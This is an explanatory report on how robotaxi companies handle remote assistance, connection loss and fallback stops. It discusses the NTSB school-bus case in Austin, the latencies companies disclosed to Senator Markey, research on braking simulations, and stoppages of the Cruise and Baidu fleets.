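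During a shooting in Austin, Texas, on March 1, 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on Nueces Street. A police officer took manual control of the car and parked it in a garage, but the ambulance had already had to take another route. Between 2:10 and 2:30 am, firefighters reported up to five more Waymos obstructing emergency routes nearby, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*. An officer can move only one car at a time, so when several block the same few streets, one person at the company needs to be able to see all of them and keep others away.

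### The wrong answer that nobody escalated

All of these steps depend on someone noticing that the problem hasn't been solved. If an operator gives a wrong answer and the vehicle accepts it, the software closes the request and the case never reaches a supervisor.

One such case happened in Austin at about 7:55 am on January 12, 2026. The main official account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary report in case HWY26FH007. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

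The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, although Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped in this situation. The car behind it also passed, and nobody crashed.

The Waymo correctly stopped for the school bus, but the remote agent's answer led it to pass it illegally. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was daylight. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that other vehicles passing the bus prompted the Waymo's query. The moving traffic may also have influenced the agent's answer, but NTSB has not explained why the agent gave it.

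The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed unsafe guidance. The third question is the most important. The agent was in Michigan, which makes the licence concern less likely, since it was mainly about Waymo's staff in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second is also a poor explanation, because the stop arms were still extended when the car drove past. Poor picture quality or a badly placed camera could still have misled the agent.

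The error was one of a series. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymos around school buses, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall for a software update to 3,067 vehicles, which it said it had completed in November. The January incident happened after the update. The NTSB later added a March 25 incident to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

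On November 9, 2026, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the incidents occurred after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out violations that no camera or officer recorded. How many of the incidents involved an agent is also unclear, so they may reflect Waymo's software more than its remote staff.

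The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the January incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Does the ADS reject unsafe advice?

The companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its ADS is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions and that the company tests this in every software release. Zoox's claim is broader, covering any guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

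The school-bus case doesn't disprove Waymo's narrower claim, because the agent answered a question of fact rather than suggesting a path into an obstacle, and the road past the bus was physically clear. But the case is strong evidence against the broader claim of a general safeguard, at least for Waymo's system. The ADS had no reliable answer of its own to compare with the reply, just as when it cannot identify the colour of a traffic light. Zoox's vehicles may handle such questions differently, but the company offered no evidence that they do.

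A company could make dangerous errors less likely by requiring more confirmation for answers that could cause serious harm if wrong. If an agent mistakenly reports that a school bus is loading children, the car waits a little longer, but if the agent fails to recognize that the bus is loading, the car may hit a child. Waymo could therefore require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, but only one to keep it waiting.

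Suppose each agent wrongly clears a car once in 1,000 such questions. If two agents' errors were independent, both would be wrong once in a million questions. In practice, both would be wrong more often than that, because they would see the same blurred picture or the same traffic flowing past the bus. If one request in twenty needed a second answer that took as long as the first, the operators' total workload would rise by only 5%.

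### Does advice amount to driving?

The case also bears on a dispute about whether remote operators are drivers. In an earlier incident in San Francisco, a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way, though no one was seriously injured. Koopman points out that people would normally call whoever decided to enter on red the driver, and he asks what the assistant was doing if not driving.

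He argues that driving and assisting lie on a spectrum, and that people who can cause a crash by giving a vehicle wrong information share some of the responsibility for driving it. He concludes that all remote assistance involving vehicle movement in current systems "probably should be called" driving. He doesn't want companies to blame every crash on remote assistants, whom he describes as "semi-disposable". He calls for a more nuanced approach that gives companies an incentive to operate safely.

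The companies reply that the automated driving system performs the whole dynamic driving task throughout. Nuro wrote that its software is always the only driver and operator of a driverless vehicle. Interiano compared Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo relies on J3016 and the AVSC guide, and says the 2025 TÜV SÜD audit examined whether its agents' activities met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

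Under the standard's terms, the companies have the better case, because the agent in Michigan did not steer, brake or watch the road continuously. NTSB also uses the term remote assistance. But the dispatcher comparison is weak here. A human truck driver who hears from a dispatcher that a school bus isn't loading can look at the flashing lights and disagree, whereas the Waymo had sent the agent a question because it needed someone else to interpret the lights.

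The label also doesn't determine who is responsible for safety. Companies could accept the standard's definition and still treat some answers as safety-critical. Waymo already does this in part by immediately revoking the certification of any agent who makes a mistake and requiring retraining before the agent returns to live work. The school-bus case supports Koopman's view that remote assistants have a role in safety, whatever the job is called. He believes the AVSC guide encourages the opposite view.

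The companies gave little evidence of how often such errors happen. Markey asked them to describe every recorded crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had never had such a crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility claimed confidentiality, Tesla did not answer the question, and Interiano repeated that Aurora's specialists don't operate the trucks. Nuro said more generally that it had had no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million autonomous miles.

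Zoox referred to the crash reports it files with NHTSA, but those would not reveal an error like the one in Austin, because no crash occurred. Waymo replied five weeks after the Austin incident and did not mention it. NTSB described the agent's answer two weeks after Waymo's reply.

### What a complete procedure needs

A complete procedure needs a time limit for each step, based on where the vehicle is. A car at the kerb can wait several minutes for a better answer, but if a car is blocking an ambulance, its case should go to a senior agent and a field crew at the same time, without waiting for the first operator to try everything. The time should be measured from when the vehicle stops or sends its request, because measuring from when an operator opens the case leaves out the time spent in the queue.

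Each case also needs one named owner until the vehicle is clear. During the blackout, an owner with a direct number could have told city staff whether a crew was on its way to the car that had stopped the ambulance. Other people can talk to the passenger or arrange the tow truck, as long as the owner knows what everyone has tried and decides when to move to the next step. Waymo's Event Response Team is the closest thing to this that any company has described.

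Someone on every shift should have the authority to take vehicles off the road, because a single case may be the first sign of a wider problem. Waymo's late suspension during the blackout is one example. This authority is also needed for errors that build up over weeks. Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9, according to AutoSpies. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide on November 18, after California had banned its cars from them. A shift manager with clear criteria could have closed the affected roads to the fleet sooner, though with some needless interruptions.

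The company needs a log that lets someone else reconstruct the case. It should record the vehicle's request, the images the operator saw, the operator's response, whether the ADS accepted it, and the time of each handover. The companies already keep some of this. May Mobility adds every suggestion to the vehicle's log and records its agents' screens during shifts, but doesn't keep the raw video stream after a session. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week.

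Audits of selected sessions are useful for coaching but weak at finding rare errors. If a company reviews 2% of its sessions at random, it has a 2% chance of finding any particular wrong answer. It could instead review every answer that sent a vehicle past a possible school bus, through a junction with an unclear signal or into an emergency scene. The review could start while the vehicle is still moving, so a second person has a chance to stop it. Agents should also be able to withdraw an answer and report their own mistakes without fear. Aurora promises not to punish staff who raise safety concerns. Waymo's immediate decertification protects the public from an agent who has made an error, but it may discourage agents from admitting errors that nobody else has noticed.

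## What does a vehicle do when its connection degrades or fails?

Every remote step in an escalation needs a working connection. Without one, the operator's answer cannot reach the vehicle and supervisors cannot see the scene. If the ADS was driving when the connection failed, it can continue by itself or pull over, but a vehicle that a person was driving remotely is left without a driver.

### How a connection fails

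Messages between a vehicle and an operator pass through the vehicle's modem, a nearby mast, the mobile carrier's network, the company's servers and the operations centre. A fault at any of these points can cut the vehicle off. Some faults affect one vehicle, and others affect the whole fleet.

| Failure | What happens | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | A tunnel, garage or tall building blocks the signal | Those in that spot |
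| Congested cell | Too many devices share one mast, so data slows down or goes missing | Those using that mast |
| Handover | Data stalls while the modem moves from one mast to the next | Usually one at a time |
| Carrier outage | The carrier's own network fails | All that rely on that carrier |
| Server fault | The company's software stops passing on messages, even with a good signal | Possibly the whole fleet |
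| Lost operations centre | A fire, power cut or evacuation takes operators away from their desks | Those whose requests go to that centre |

Mobile carriers plan for phone users, most of whom download more than they send. A robotaxi sends its remote operator video from several cameras and receives only short messages in return, so the video tends to suffer first when a cell is busy. Cells also fill up at the same times and places as streets do, such as after a concert, so the connection may be worst when the most vehicles need help.

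Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that even redundant networks cannot guarantee a connection, because a company can fit a spare modem but cannot add phone masts or keep other people off the network. One of the four researchers works for Vay, a German remote driving company.

### How the system notices a failure

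The simplest way to test the connection is for the vehicle and the server to send each other a short message, often called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals. Each side treats several missing messages in a row as a sign that the link is down. Both sides have to check because a connection can fail in only one direction. A vehicle that still receives messages cannot detect that its video has stopped reaching the server unless the server confirms each delivery.

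Heartbeats detect a lost connection but can miss a poor one, so a system also needs to measure latency, packet loss (the share of data that never arrives) and video quality. A frozen picture is especially dangerous because it can look like a quiet street. Each frame needs a time stamp so the software can warn the operator when the picture is old.

A vehicle that stopped at the first missing message would stop constantly. Suppose a vehicle drives around the clock and sends ten check messages a second, of which 1% go missing at random. Declaring a failure after three misses in a row would cause a little under one false alarm per vehicle per day, or about 860 a day in a fleet of 1,000. Waiting for five misses would cut this to about one false alarm every 12 days for the whole fleet, but would delay the reaction by another 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres. Real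 losses come in bunches, for example during a handover, so a company would probably need a longer limit than this calculation suggests.

The right limit on an interruption also depends on whether the remote operator or the vehicle is driving. A remote driver who loses the video for half a second at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres without seeing the road. If a self-driving vehicle has stopped at roadworks to wait for advice, losing the link for five seconds only delays the answer.

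Restoring remote control should require stronger evidence, such as ten seconds of steady connection, than withdrawing it. Otherwise a vehicle at the edge of a coverage gap could repeatedly lose and regain remote control.

None of the seven companies that replied to Markey gave a time limit or a quality threshold in its letter.

### The latencies that companies have disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the companies for their average and worst-case latency. His office's report combines figures from their letters with their answers to its follow-up questions. The last column shows how far a car travels at 30 mph during each latency period.

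| Company | One-way latency | Type of figure | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Median | 2.0 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Median | 3.4 m |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | Usual range | 1.3 to 1.9 m |
| May Mobility | 500 ms | Worst case | 6.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not specified | 2.7 m |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 ms | Not specified | 4.0 m |
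| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 ms | Not specified | 1.1 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms | Worst case | 4.5 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | | |

Speed matters as much as latency. At 10 mph, a car covers only 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds.

The figures are hard to compare because some are medians and others are worst cases. Half of Waymo's messages take longer than its medians, by an unknown amount, so Zoox's worst case could look poor beside Waymo's median even if Zoox had the better connection. A worst case also excludes messages that never arrive, so May Mobility's 500 milliseconds doesn't show how often its link drops altogether. The gap between Motional's two figures is consistent with the difference between sending video and sending short commands, although the company may also have measured the two directions differently.

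Waymo and Markey's office disagree about whether distance affects latency. Waymo argues that the network route matters much more than physical distance. It points out that its US centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. The office replies that Waymo's figures show higher latency from abroad.

Both sides are partly right. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so 1,000 miles adds only about 8 milliseconds. The roughly 11,000 kilometres between California and the Philippines add at least 55 milliseconds, more than half of the extra 100 that Waymo reports.

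That extra delay matters little for remote assistance, where most of the wait is for the operator. If a reply takes five seconds in total, cutting 100 milliseconds from the network delay shortens the wait by 2%. The total time an answer takes matters more, especially when the ADS cannot check the answer itself, as in the school-bus case in Austin.

In remote driving, delay affects every movement of the wheel and pedals, and the delay from car to operator adds to the delay from operator to car. Motional does not drive its cars remotely, but at its latencies in the two directions, a remotely driven car at 30 mph would travel 5.1 metres further before braking than with the same driver on board.

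Markey's office, citing a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues, says research suggests that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It does not specify whether the figure is one-way or round-trip. If it is round-trip, a one-way latency of 150 milliseconds would reach it. The office notes that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance, so the 300-millisecond figure should not serve as a limit for companies whose operators only give advice.

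### A graded response

A vehicle can keep driving when its connection first gets worse. The table lists the possible responses from the mildest to the most disruptive. No company has published a full sequence, but the last column shows which steps appear in the letters to Markey or in J3016.

| Response | When it fits | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another carrier or operations centre | One carrier or site has failed | Waymo has "protocols for failover" between sites; Aurora plans for network disruptions |
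| Lower the video quality | The link is slow but steady | Nuro's system adapts to network conditions |
| Refuse new or late commands | Messages arrive too late to trust | May Mobility blocks expired commands; Tesla checks the connection before accepting any |
| Finish the manoeuvre on board | The link fails during a turn or lane change | Follows from Waymo's and Zoox's claims that their cars can drive without it |
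| Pull over | The link has not come back within the time limit | Waymo; Zoox says its cars are able to |
| Stop in the lane | The vehicle cannot safely go any further | J3016, as an example of "failure mitigation" |

Lowering the video quality keeps the operator connected but can hide important details, such as the colour of a distant traffic light. If the vehicle is stationary, one sharp photograph may be more useful than blurred video. The operator also needs to know that the picture is poor, or they are more likely to give a wrong answer with confidence.

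Refusing late commands keeps the vehicle from acting on advice about a scene that has since changed. May Mobility's system checks for expired commands, but the company did not disclose how long a command stays valid. A second or two might be too long for an approval to enter a junction, while a new destination could stay valid for minutes.

A vehicle halfway across a junction should normally clear it before reacting to a lost link. An ADS can do this if it can plan the rest of the route itself. A vehicle that was following an operator's path around an obstruction may have to stop partway if it needed another approval to continue.

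Brettin and colleagues cite a review by Zhang, who says remotely operated vehicles should anticipate a loss of connection and enter a safe mode before it happens. For example, a car approaching a known coverage gap could avoid starting a complicated manoeuvre that might need remote help halfway through. If the connection does fail, Zhang says the vehicle should stop, pull over or drive itself to safety, depending on how long the interruption lasts.

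### What the companies say their vehicles do

| Company | Stated response to a lost link | What the statement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The car can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over | How long the link must be unstable first, and how far the car may drive |
| Zoox | The ADS can operate fully without the link, including pulling over | Whether the car finishes its trip or pulls over, and when |
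| Motional | The car moves to a safe position or stays in one, and comes to a controlled stop | How soon, and whether a traffic lane can count as safe |
| Nuro | The vehicle comes to "a safe state" after a total loss | When a loss counts as total, and what happens on a poor link |
| Aurora | The truck can operate safely without its specialists | How long it may drive out of contact |
| Tesla | The system checks the connection before it accepts commands | What the car does if the link fails afterwards |
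| May Mobility | None given | The whole response |

Waymo and Zoox emphasise that their cars can drive without a connection, while Motional and Nuro emphasise that theirs stop. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because a Waymo that cannot keep a stable connection also ends up at the side of the road. In its statement, Zoox describes what its car can do without a connection, but does not say whether the car will complete its trip or pull over at the first chance.

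How long a car keeps driving after it loses its connection affects passengers and traffic. If it pulled over after two seconds, brief gaps in coverage would interrupt many trips. Driving on for 20 minutes would avoid most of those interruptions, but nobody at the company could see the car or speak to its passenger during that time.

Markey's office takes the policy of pulling over as a sign that the vehicles depend on their operators, but this is only partly convincing because companies have other reasons to stop. Motional says it stops its cars as a precaution and to keep track of its fleet. A company also has good reason to end a trip when it can no longer hear a passenger's call for help, even if the ADS is driving well.

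The companies assume that the ADS can reach a safe place by itself. The office's stronger point is that a vehicle may have asked for help precisely because it could not find a way forward. If the link fails then, the vehicle may have to stay where it is. The letters don't describe any tests of a link failing while a vehicle is stuck.

### Spare carriers and spare centres

A vehicle with two modems can use two carriers at once or switch between them. Suppose each carrier is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day. If their failures were unrelated, both would be unavailable for about 9 seconds a day. But a tunnel blocks both signals, and carriers often share masts or power supplies. If a fifth of each carrier's outages also affected the other, the vehicle would be cut off for about 3 minutes a day, roughly 20 times as long.

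Nuro wrote that its system has "multiple backups" for the connection, and Motional mentioned redundancy at several layers, but neither said whether these measures include a second carrier. Zoox's cars communicate over a private, isolated wireless network, which should help keep intruders out. Zoox did not say whether the network relies on a public carrier's masts.

A spare mobile carrier doesn't help if the operations centre fails. Tesla's staff in Palo Alto serve as a backup for its Austin service, but Motional and May Mobility each have only one centre. Losing it could leave every car in the fleet without help, even if their mobile connections still worked. The server would continue to send heartbeats, so the system also has to check that an operator is there to respond.

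Two centres can fail together if they use the same servers, so the most useful test of a backup is to switch off the main system and see whether the backup still runs. Waymo did not give Markey any results from such a test.

### When a person is driving remotely

Some remotely driven cars have no ADS, so nothing on board can take over the driving if the connection fails. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary driver aids cannot take over either, because automatic emergency braking reacts only when a crash is imminent and lane-keeping systems need a human to supervise them. Many current designs therefore brake to a standstill as soon as the link fails.

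An ADS on board may not be able to stop a car safely when the connection fails. Brettin, Salem and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks that its ADS can't handle. A remote operator takes over and is driving it between the cones when the connection fails. The operator can no longer control the car, and the ADS may be unable to plan a safe stop because it could not interpret the roadworks. The researchers call this an "undefined state", in which the car might hit a worker or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

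One proposal would allow remote driving only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without the operator or the connection. A separate onboard system, built only for this purpose, would bring the vehicle to that condition. Signal strength would still affect how well the service worked, but safety would no longer depend on it.

The idea is plausible because stopping safely is easier than driving on. A system might detect the cones and workers and stop clear of them without knowing which lane leads out. But it would still need sensors and software that work where the ADS does not. The researchers illustrate the concept with an example rather than a road test. The concept also departs from ISO 23793-1, an international standard in which the ADS itself performs the minimal risk manoeuvre.

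BSI's guidance on remote operation similarly calls for enough onboard self-driving ability to carry out such a manoeuvre when the link fails. According to Brettin, Salem and colleagues, the guidance describes stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

### How often braking could cause a collision

The 2025 study simulated the braking fallback in about 186,000 starting scenes taken from drone recordings of a straight city street, each with one vehicle following another. In every scene, the front vehicle lost its connection and braked, and the simulation tested whether a human driver behind it would stop in time. One model of that driver braked steadily after a fixed reaction time, and the other adjusted its braking to the gap ahead.

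| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions after firm braking (3.41 m/s²) | Collisions after gentle braking (1.71 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1% | Almost none |
| 1.0 s | 8 to 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27 to 47% | 6 to 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49 to 73% | 19 to 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65 to 86% | 37 to 83% |

The ranges show the results of the two driver models. These results differ most at long reaction times, so the highest percentages depend heavily on how the simulated driver brakes.

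These are shares of simulated scenes and do not predict how often real cars would crash. The simulation did not include how often a connection fails or how often another car is close behind. Many of the scenes are successive moments from the same pair of vehicles, and 63 of them come from one pair. The longer reaction times are cautious assumptions, since the 2-second figure is meant to cover the "overwhelming majority" of drivers and many would react faster.

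The comparison between firm and gentle braking is more reliable than any single percentage. Gentle braking gives the driver behind more time, but a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 56 metres to stop, compared with 28 metres under firm braking. Over the extra distance, it could leave its lane or hit something in front, and the simulation counted neither.

This trade-off depends on speed. Tesla limits its remote drivers to 10 mph, and a car braking firmly from that speed stops in about 3 metres. Simply stopping is therefore much easier to justify for Tesla, which uses remote driving as a last resort, than for a car driven remotely through normal traffic.

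### Keeping a safe stopping path ready

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich developed a method called the free corridor. The operator's screen shows the path the vehicle would follow if the connection failed at that moment. The operator has to drive so that this path stays clear of obstacles. If the connection fails, the vehicle brakes along the path the operator has already checked.

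The corridor must be as long as the vehicle's stopping distance plus the distance it covers before it detects the failure. At 50 km/h with a half-second time limit, that is about 35 metres with firm braking and 63 metres with gentle braking. At 30 km/h it is only about 14 and 24 metres, so slowing down is the easiest way to keep the corridor clear on a busy street.

According to the 2025 study, this approach has several limits. On narrow or winding streets, the operator may be unable to keep a long corridor clear, and a short corridor forces the car to brake hard, which brings back the risk of being hit from behind. A pedestrian hidden by a parked van can step into a corridor that looked empty when the link failed. Human drivers face that danger too, but they can react to what they see.

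Another method from Munich, by Brecht and Diermeyer, takes moving objects into account. The operator draws possible paths, and the vehicle rates the risk of each by predicting what might cross it from the side. The vehicle can then choose a path that includes slowing down. This method reduces one weakness of the free corridor, but it needs working onboard detection and prediction, which a car without an ADS may not have.

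### Predicting the connection along a route

A company can also try to avoid poor connections. Neumeier and Facchi proposed a route planner that keeps remotely driven vehicles on roads with adequate network performance. Their system also lowers the speed limit when the network gets worse, with separate limits for the gap to the vehicle ahead, the braking distance and bends in the road.

Hans and colleagues also proposed a procedure for approving new areas. The company first examines local conditions such as speed limits, then predicts how often the connection will fail there. It checks the connection, the vehicle and the operators before opening the area, and keeps monitoring it afterwards. If conditions change, vehicles go into a minimal risk state until the company has reassessed the area.

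A prediction model is useful because proving a low failure rate by driving takes a great deal of data. To be 95% confident that the link fails less than once in 10,000 kilometres, a company would have to drive about 30,000 kilometres without a failure. It would need to repeat much of this driving whenever a carrier changed its network.

Prediction works best for permanent gaps in coverage, such as tunnels. It works much less well when a crowd overloads one mast for an hour, and it cannot identify a server failure in advance. Brettin, Braun and colleagues similarly conclude that better routes, lower speeds and faster hardware reduce the effects of a poor connection but cannot rule out a complete loss.

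### Fleets that stopped after a network or server fault

The best-documented case involves Cruise in San Francisco. Around midnight on June 28, 2022, two Cruise cars near Golden Gate Park did not move when the light turned green, according to WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Internal messages seen by WIRED showed that nearly 60 vehicles were disabled over 90 minutes after they "lost touch with a Cruise server", as quoted in SFist's *GM Cruise robotaxis froze and blocked SF streets far more frequently* (2022).

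After a server outage stopped Cruise's driverless cars, staff had to go out and move each one, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Server outage causes Cruise self driving cars to block traffic*. Stopped cars blocked the street at one junction in the Fillmore district for a couple of hours until employees arrived, according to Engadget's *A swarm of Cruise robotaxis blocked San Francisco traffic for hours*. A server fault can stop cars even when the mobile signal is good, and it also disables the remote tools that would normally help clear the jam. During the 2025 blackout, requests could still reach Waymo's agents, but the agents were slow to answer.

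A 20-minute failure on May 18 had already left Cruise cars stopped in the street. Data Center Dynamics reported that an anonymous employee wrote to the CPUC that the company lost contact with its driverless vehicles "with regularity". This is one person's account and the phrase gives no rate, but the internal messages support the general claim. Jalopnik's *Cruise Server Crash Causes Self-Driving Car Blockades On San Francisco Streets* reports that Smith, the legal scholar, told WIRED such losses might breach Cruise's permits, which required a two-way link.

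In a smaller stoppage in August 2023, nearly a dozen Cruise cars stood on Vallejo Street in the North Beach district with their hazard lights on and blocked traffic for about 15 minutes, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*. They had lost their internet connection for a few minutes. The street stayed blocked longer than the connection was down, which suggests that a fleet needs a quick way to restart as well as a safe way to stop.

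These cars had an ADS that could drive without a person on board, yet they stopped in traffic when they lost contact. Either the ADS needed something from the server to continue, or Cruise had set the cars to stop when the connection dropped. The available accounts don't establish which.

The cause of a larger stoppage in China is less certain. On the evening of March 31, 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report in The Standard. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Nobody was injured, but local media reported some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

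Later articles attribute the stoppage to a lost connection. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a contributor's article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, claims without naming a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered a stop in place. It also reports several rear-end collisions, the hazard that the braking simulation examined. *Около 200 автономни таксита блокираха внезапно в Китай*, published in early May by the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg, also describes a loss of connection but adds that Baidu had not fully explained it. It puts the number of cars at about 200.

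Either a lost cloud connection or a faulty software update would explain why so many cars stopped at once. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. If 100 to 200 of them stopped, most of the fleet kept going, was already parked or is missing from the count. Baidu's connection records would show whether the cars that stopped had lost their link first.

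Chinese authorities froze new robotaxi permits after the stoppage. By late July they had started granting them again, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).

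## When is stopping the wrong response?

A car that stops when something fails cannot run into anyone, but other people still have to get past it and its passengers still have to get out. Under J3016, a minimal risk condition only has to reduce the risk of a crash. Brettin, Salem and colleagues distinguish this from a "safe state", in which a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. A car stopped just past a blind bend may be in a minimal risk condition but not in a safe state.

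The legal scholar Smith has argued for four years that J3016 should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. If a car waiting for help pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than Level 4.

### Four choices after a lost connection

The right response depends on what has failed. For a car with a faulty brake or sensor, every extra metre of driving adds risk. A car that has lost only its connection can still detect the road and steer, so the table applies to cars with a working ADS.

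| Choice | Risk to passengers | Risk to other road users | Risk to emergency services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the destination | They cannot call the company for help on the way | The car may get stuck in traffic with nobody to advise it | The company cannot steer the car away from an incident |
| Continue to a good stopping place | They are out of contact for a short time, then have to finish the trip another way | The same, but for less time | Low, if the place is clear of emergency routes |
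| Pull over at once | They may have to get out somewhere dark or isolated | The car may cut across a cycle lane or block a bus stop | The car may block a hydrant or a fire station |
| Stop in the lane | Another vehicle may hit them from behind, or they may have to step out into traffic | Drivers meet a sudden obstacle and a queue forms | The car may close a narrow street completely |

It is usually best for an ADS that is working properly to continue to a good stopping place, because a minute or two of extra driving avoids most of the harm from a badly placed stop. A good place is out of the traffic lanes, clear of tracks and emergency entrances, and wide enough to open the doors. It should also have a mobile signal, because a remote operator cannot help a car without one.

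On a city street, traffic is slow and there is often free kerb within a block or two. At 20 mph, driving another 100 metres takes 11 seconds, so pulling over at once saves little time and can leave the car in a worse place. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes several driverless cars in Austin that pulled over as a safety response during severe weather in 2024 but partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp.

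A tram cannot steer around a stopped car, so one car on the track can hold up a whole line. According to Tandon and colleagues, SFMTA reported in 2023 that robotaxis had repeatedly blocked buses, light rail and streetcars with unplanned stops. A car that loses its connection on a tram track should therefore leave the track first. Pulling over to the kerb is safe only if it leaves enough room for a tram to pass.

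If a car loses its connection in a tunnel, driving out is much better than stopping, unless the road ahead is blocked. The tunnel may have cut the connection. Driving through a one-kilometre tunnel at 30 mph takes about 75 seconds, so a car that stops after a minute without a signal would stop inside, where it still has no signal and no operator can restart it. Many tunnels have no shoulder, and a stopped car could trap people behind it during a fire.

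Stopping in the lane is most dangerous on a motorway because traffic is moving fast. A driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs about 180 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with about 53 metres from 30 mph. A crash at the higher speed also involves nearly five times as much energy. The hard shoulder is much safer than the lane, but an exit two miles ahead is less than two minutes away, and passengers can get out more safely there.

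### Research on where and how to stop

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare stops in a lane with stops on the hard shoulder, on motorways and on urban or rural roads. They conclude that a car stopped in a motorway lane should rejoin traffic or reach the shoulder if it can. Moving it is also risky, because a faulty car may swerve into the next lane, or a remote operator may lose the connection halfway and leave the car in a worse position.

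The hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway, but rejoining fast traffic from a standstill can be dangerous. Even if the car is working again, an operator may decide that it is safer to leave it there. This is an argument against pulling over as soon as the connection drops, because a 30-second failure could leave a working car on the shoulder until someone collects it.

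Kröger and Brettin based this comparison on judgement, and their risk levels are only illustrative. They also took five of nearly 30 possible reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and used a series of yes-or-no questions to trace what might follow. At most eight knowledgeable people took part in the two brainstorming sessions. In most of the cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or in conditions it was not designed for. The method is good at finding awkward situations but cannot show how often they occur.

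Gyllenhammar and colleagues judge a minimal risk condition by how often vehicles enter it, how risky the position is and how easily someone can resolve it. By that test, a rule that makes cars stop at the kerb many times a day could create more risk than one that very rarely makes them stop in a lane.

The order of braking and steering also matters. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) compares a faulty vehicle that brakes in its lane with one that leaves the lane before braking. Braking in the lane opened a larger gap in the traffic, which the vehicle behind took longer to close. This favours leaving the lane first when there is room, although the comparison covers only vehicles that manage to do so.

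Braking also risks a collision from behind. Brettin, Braun and colleagues simulated this risk and point out that a following driver can anticipate braking for a red light or a pedestrian but has no warning of a lost connection. Harder braking by the following driver helped little when the car in front also braked harder. With a one-second reaction time, about 10% of the simulated scenes ended in a collision when both cars braked at 6.5 m/s², compared with about 9% at 3.41 m/s².

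The simulation covers the seconds in which a car brakes but not the minutes it then stands still. There is little evidence about that later period. Tandon and colleagues cite a statement at a 2024 hearing that driverless cars "stop suddenly" and cause accidents, and there are unsourced reports of rear-end collisions in Wuhan, but neither includes a rate.

The crash reports that companies file with NHTSA could help measure the risk of stopping. A useful figure would be the number of times another driver hit a robotaxi in a minimal risk condition, divided by the hours robotaxis spent in that condition. Counting every stationary robotaxi that was hit would mislead, because many would have been waiting at a red light like any other car.

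### When the fallback caused the injury

A fallback manoeuvre injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before its final stop. This account is from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

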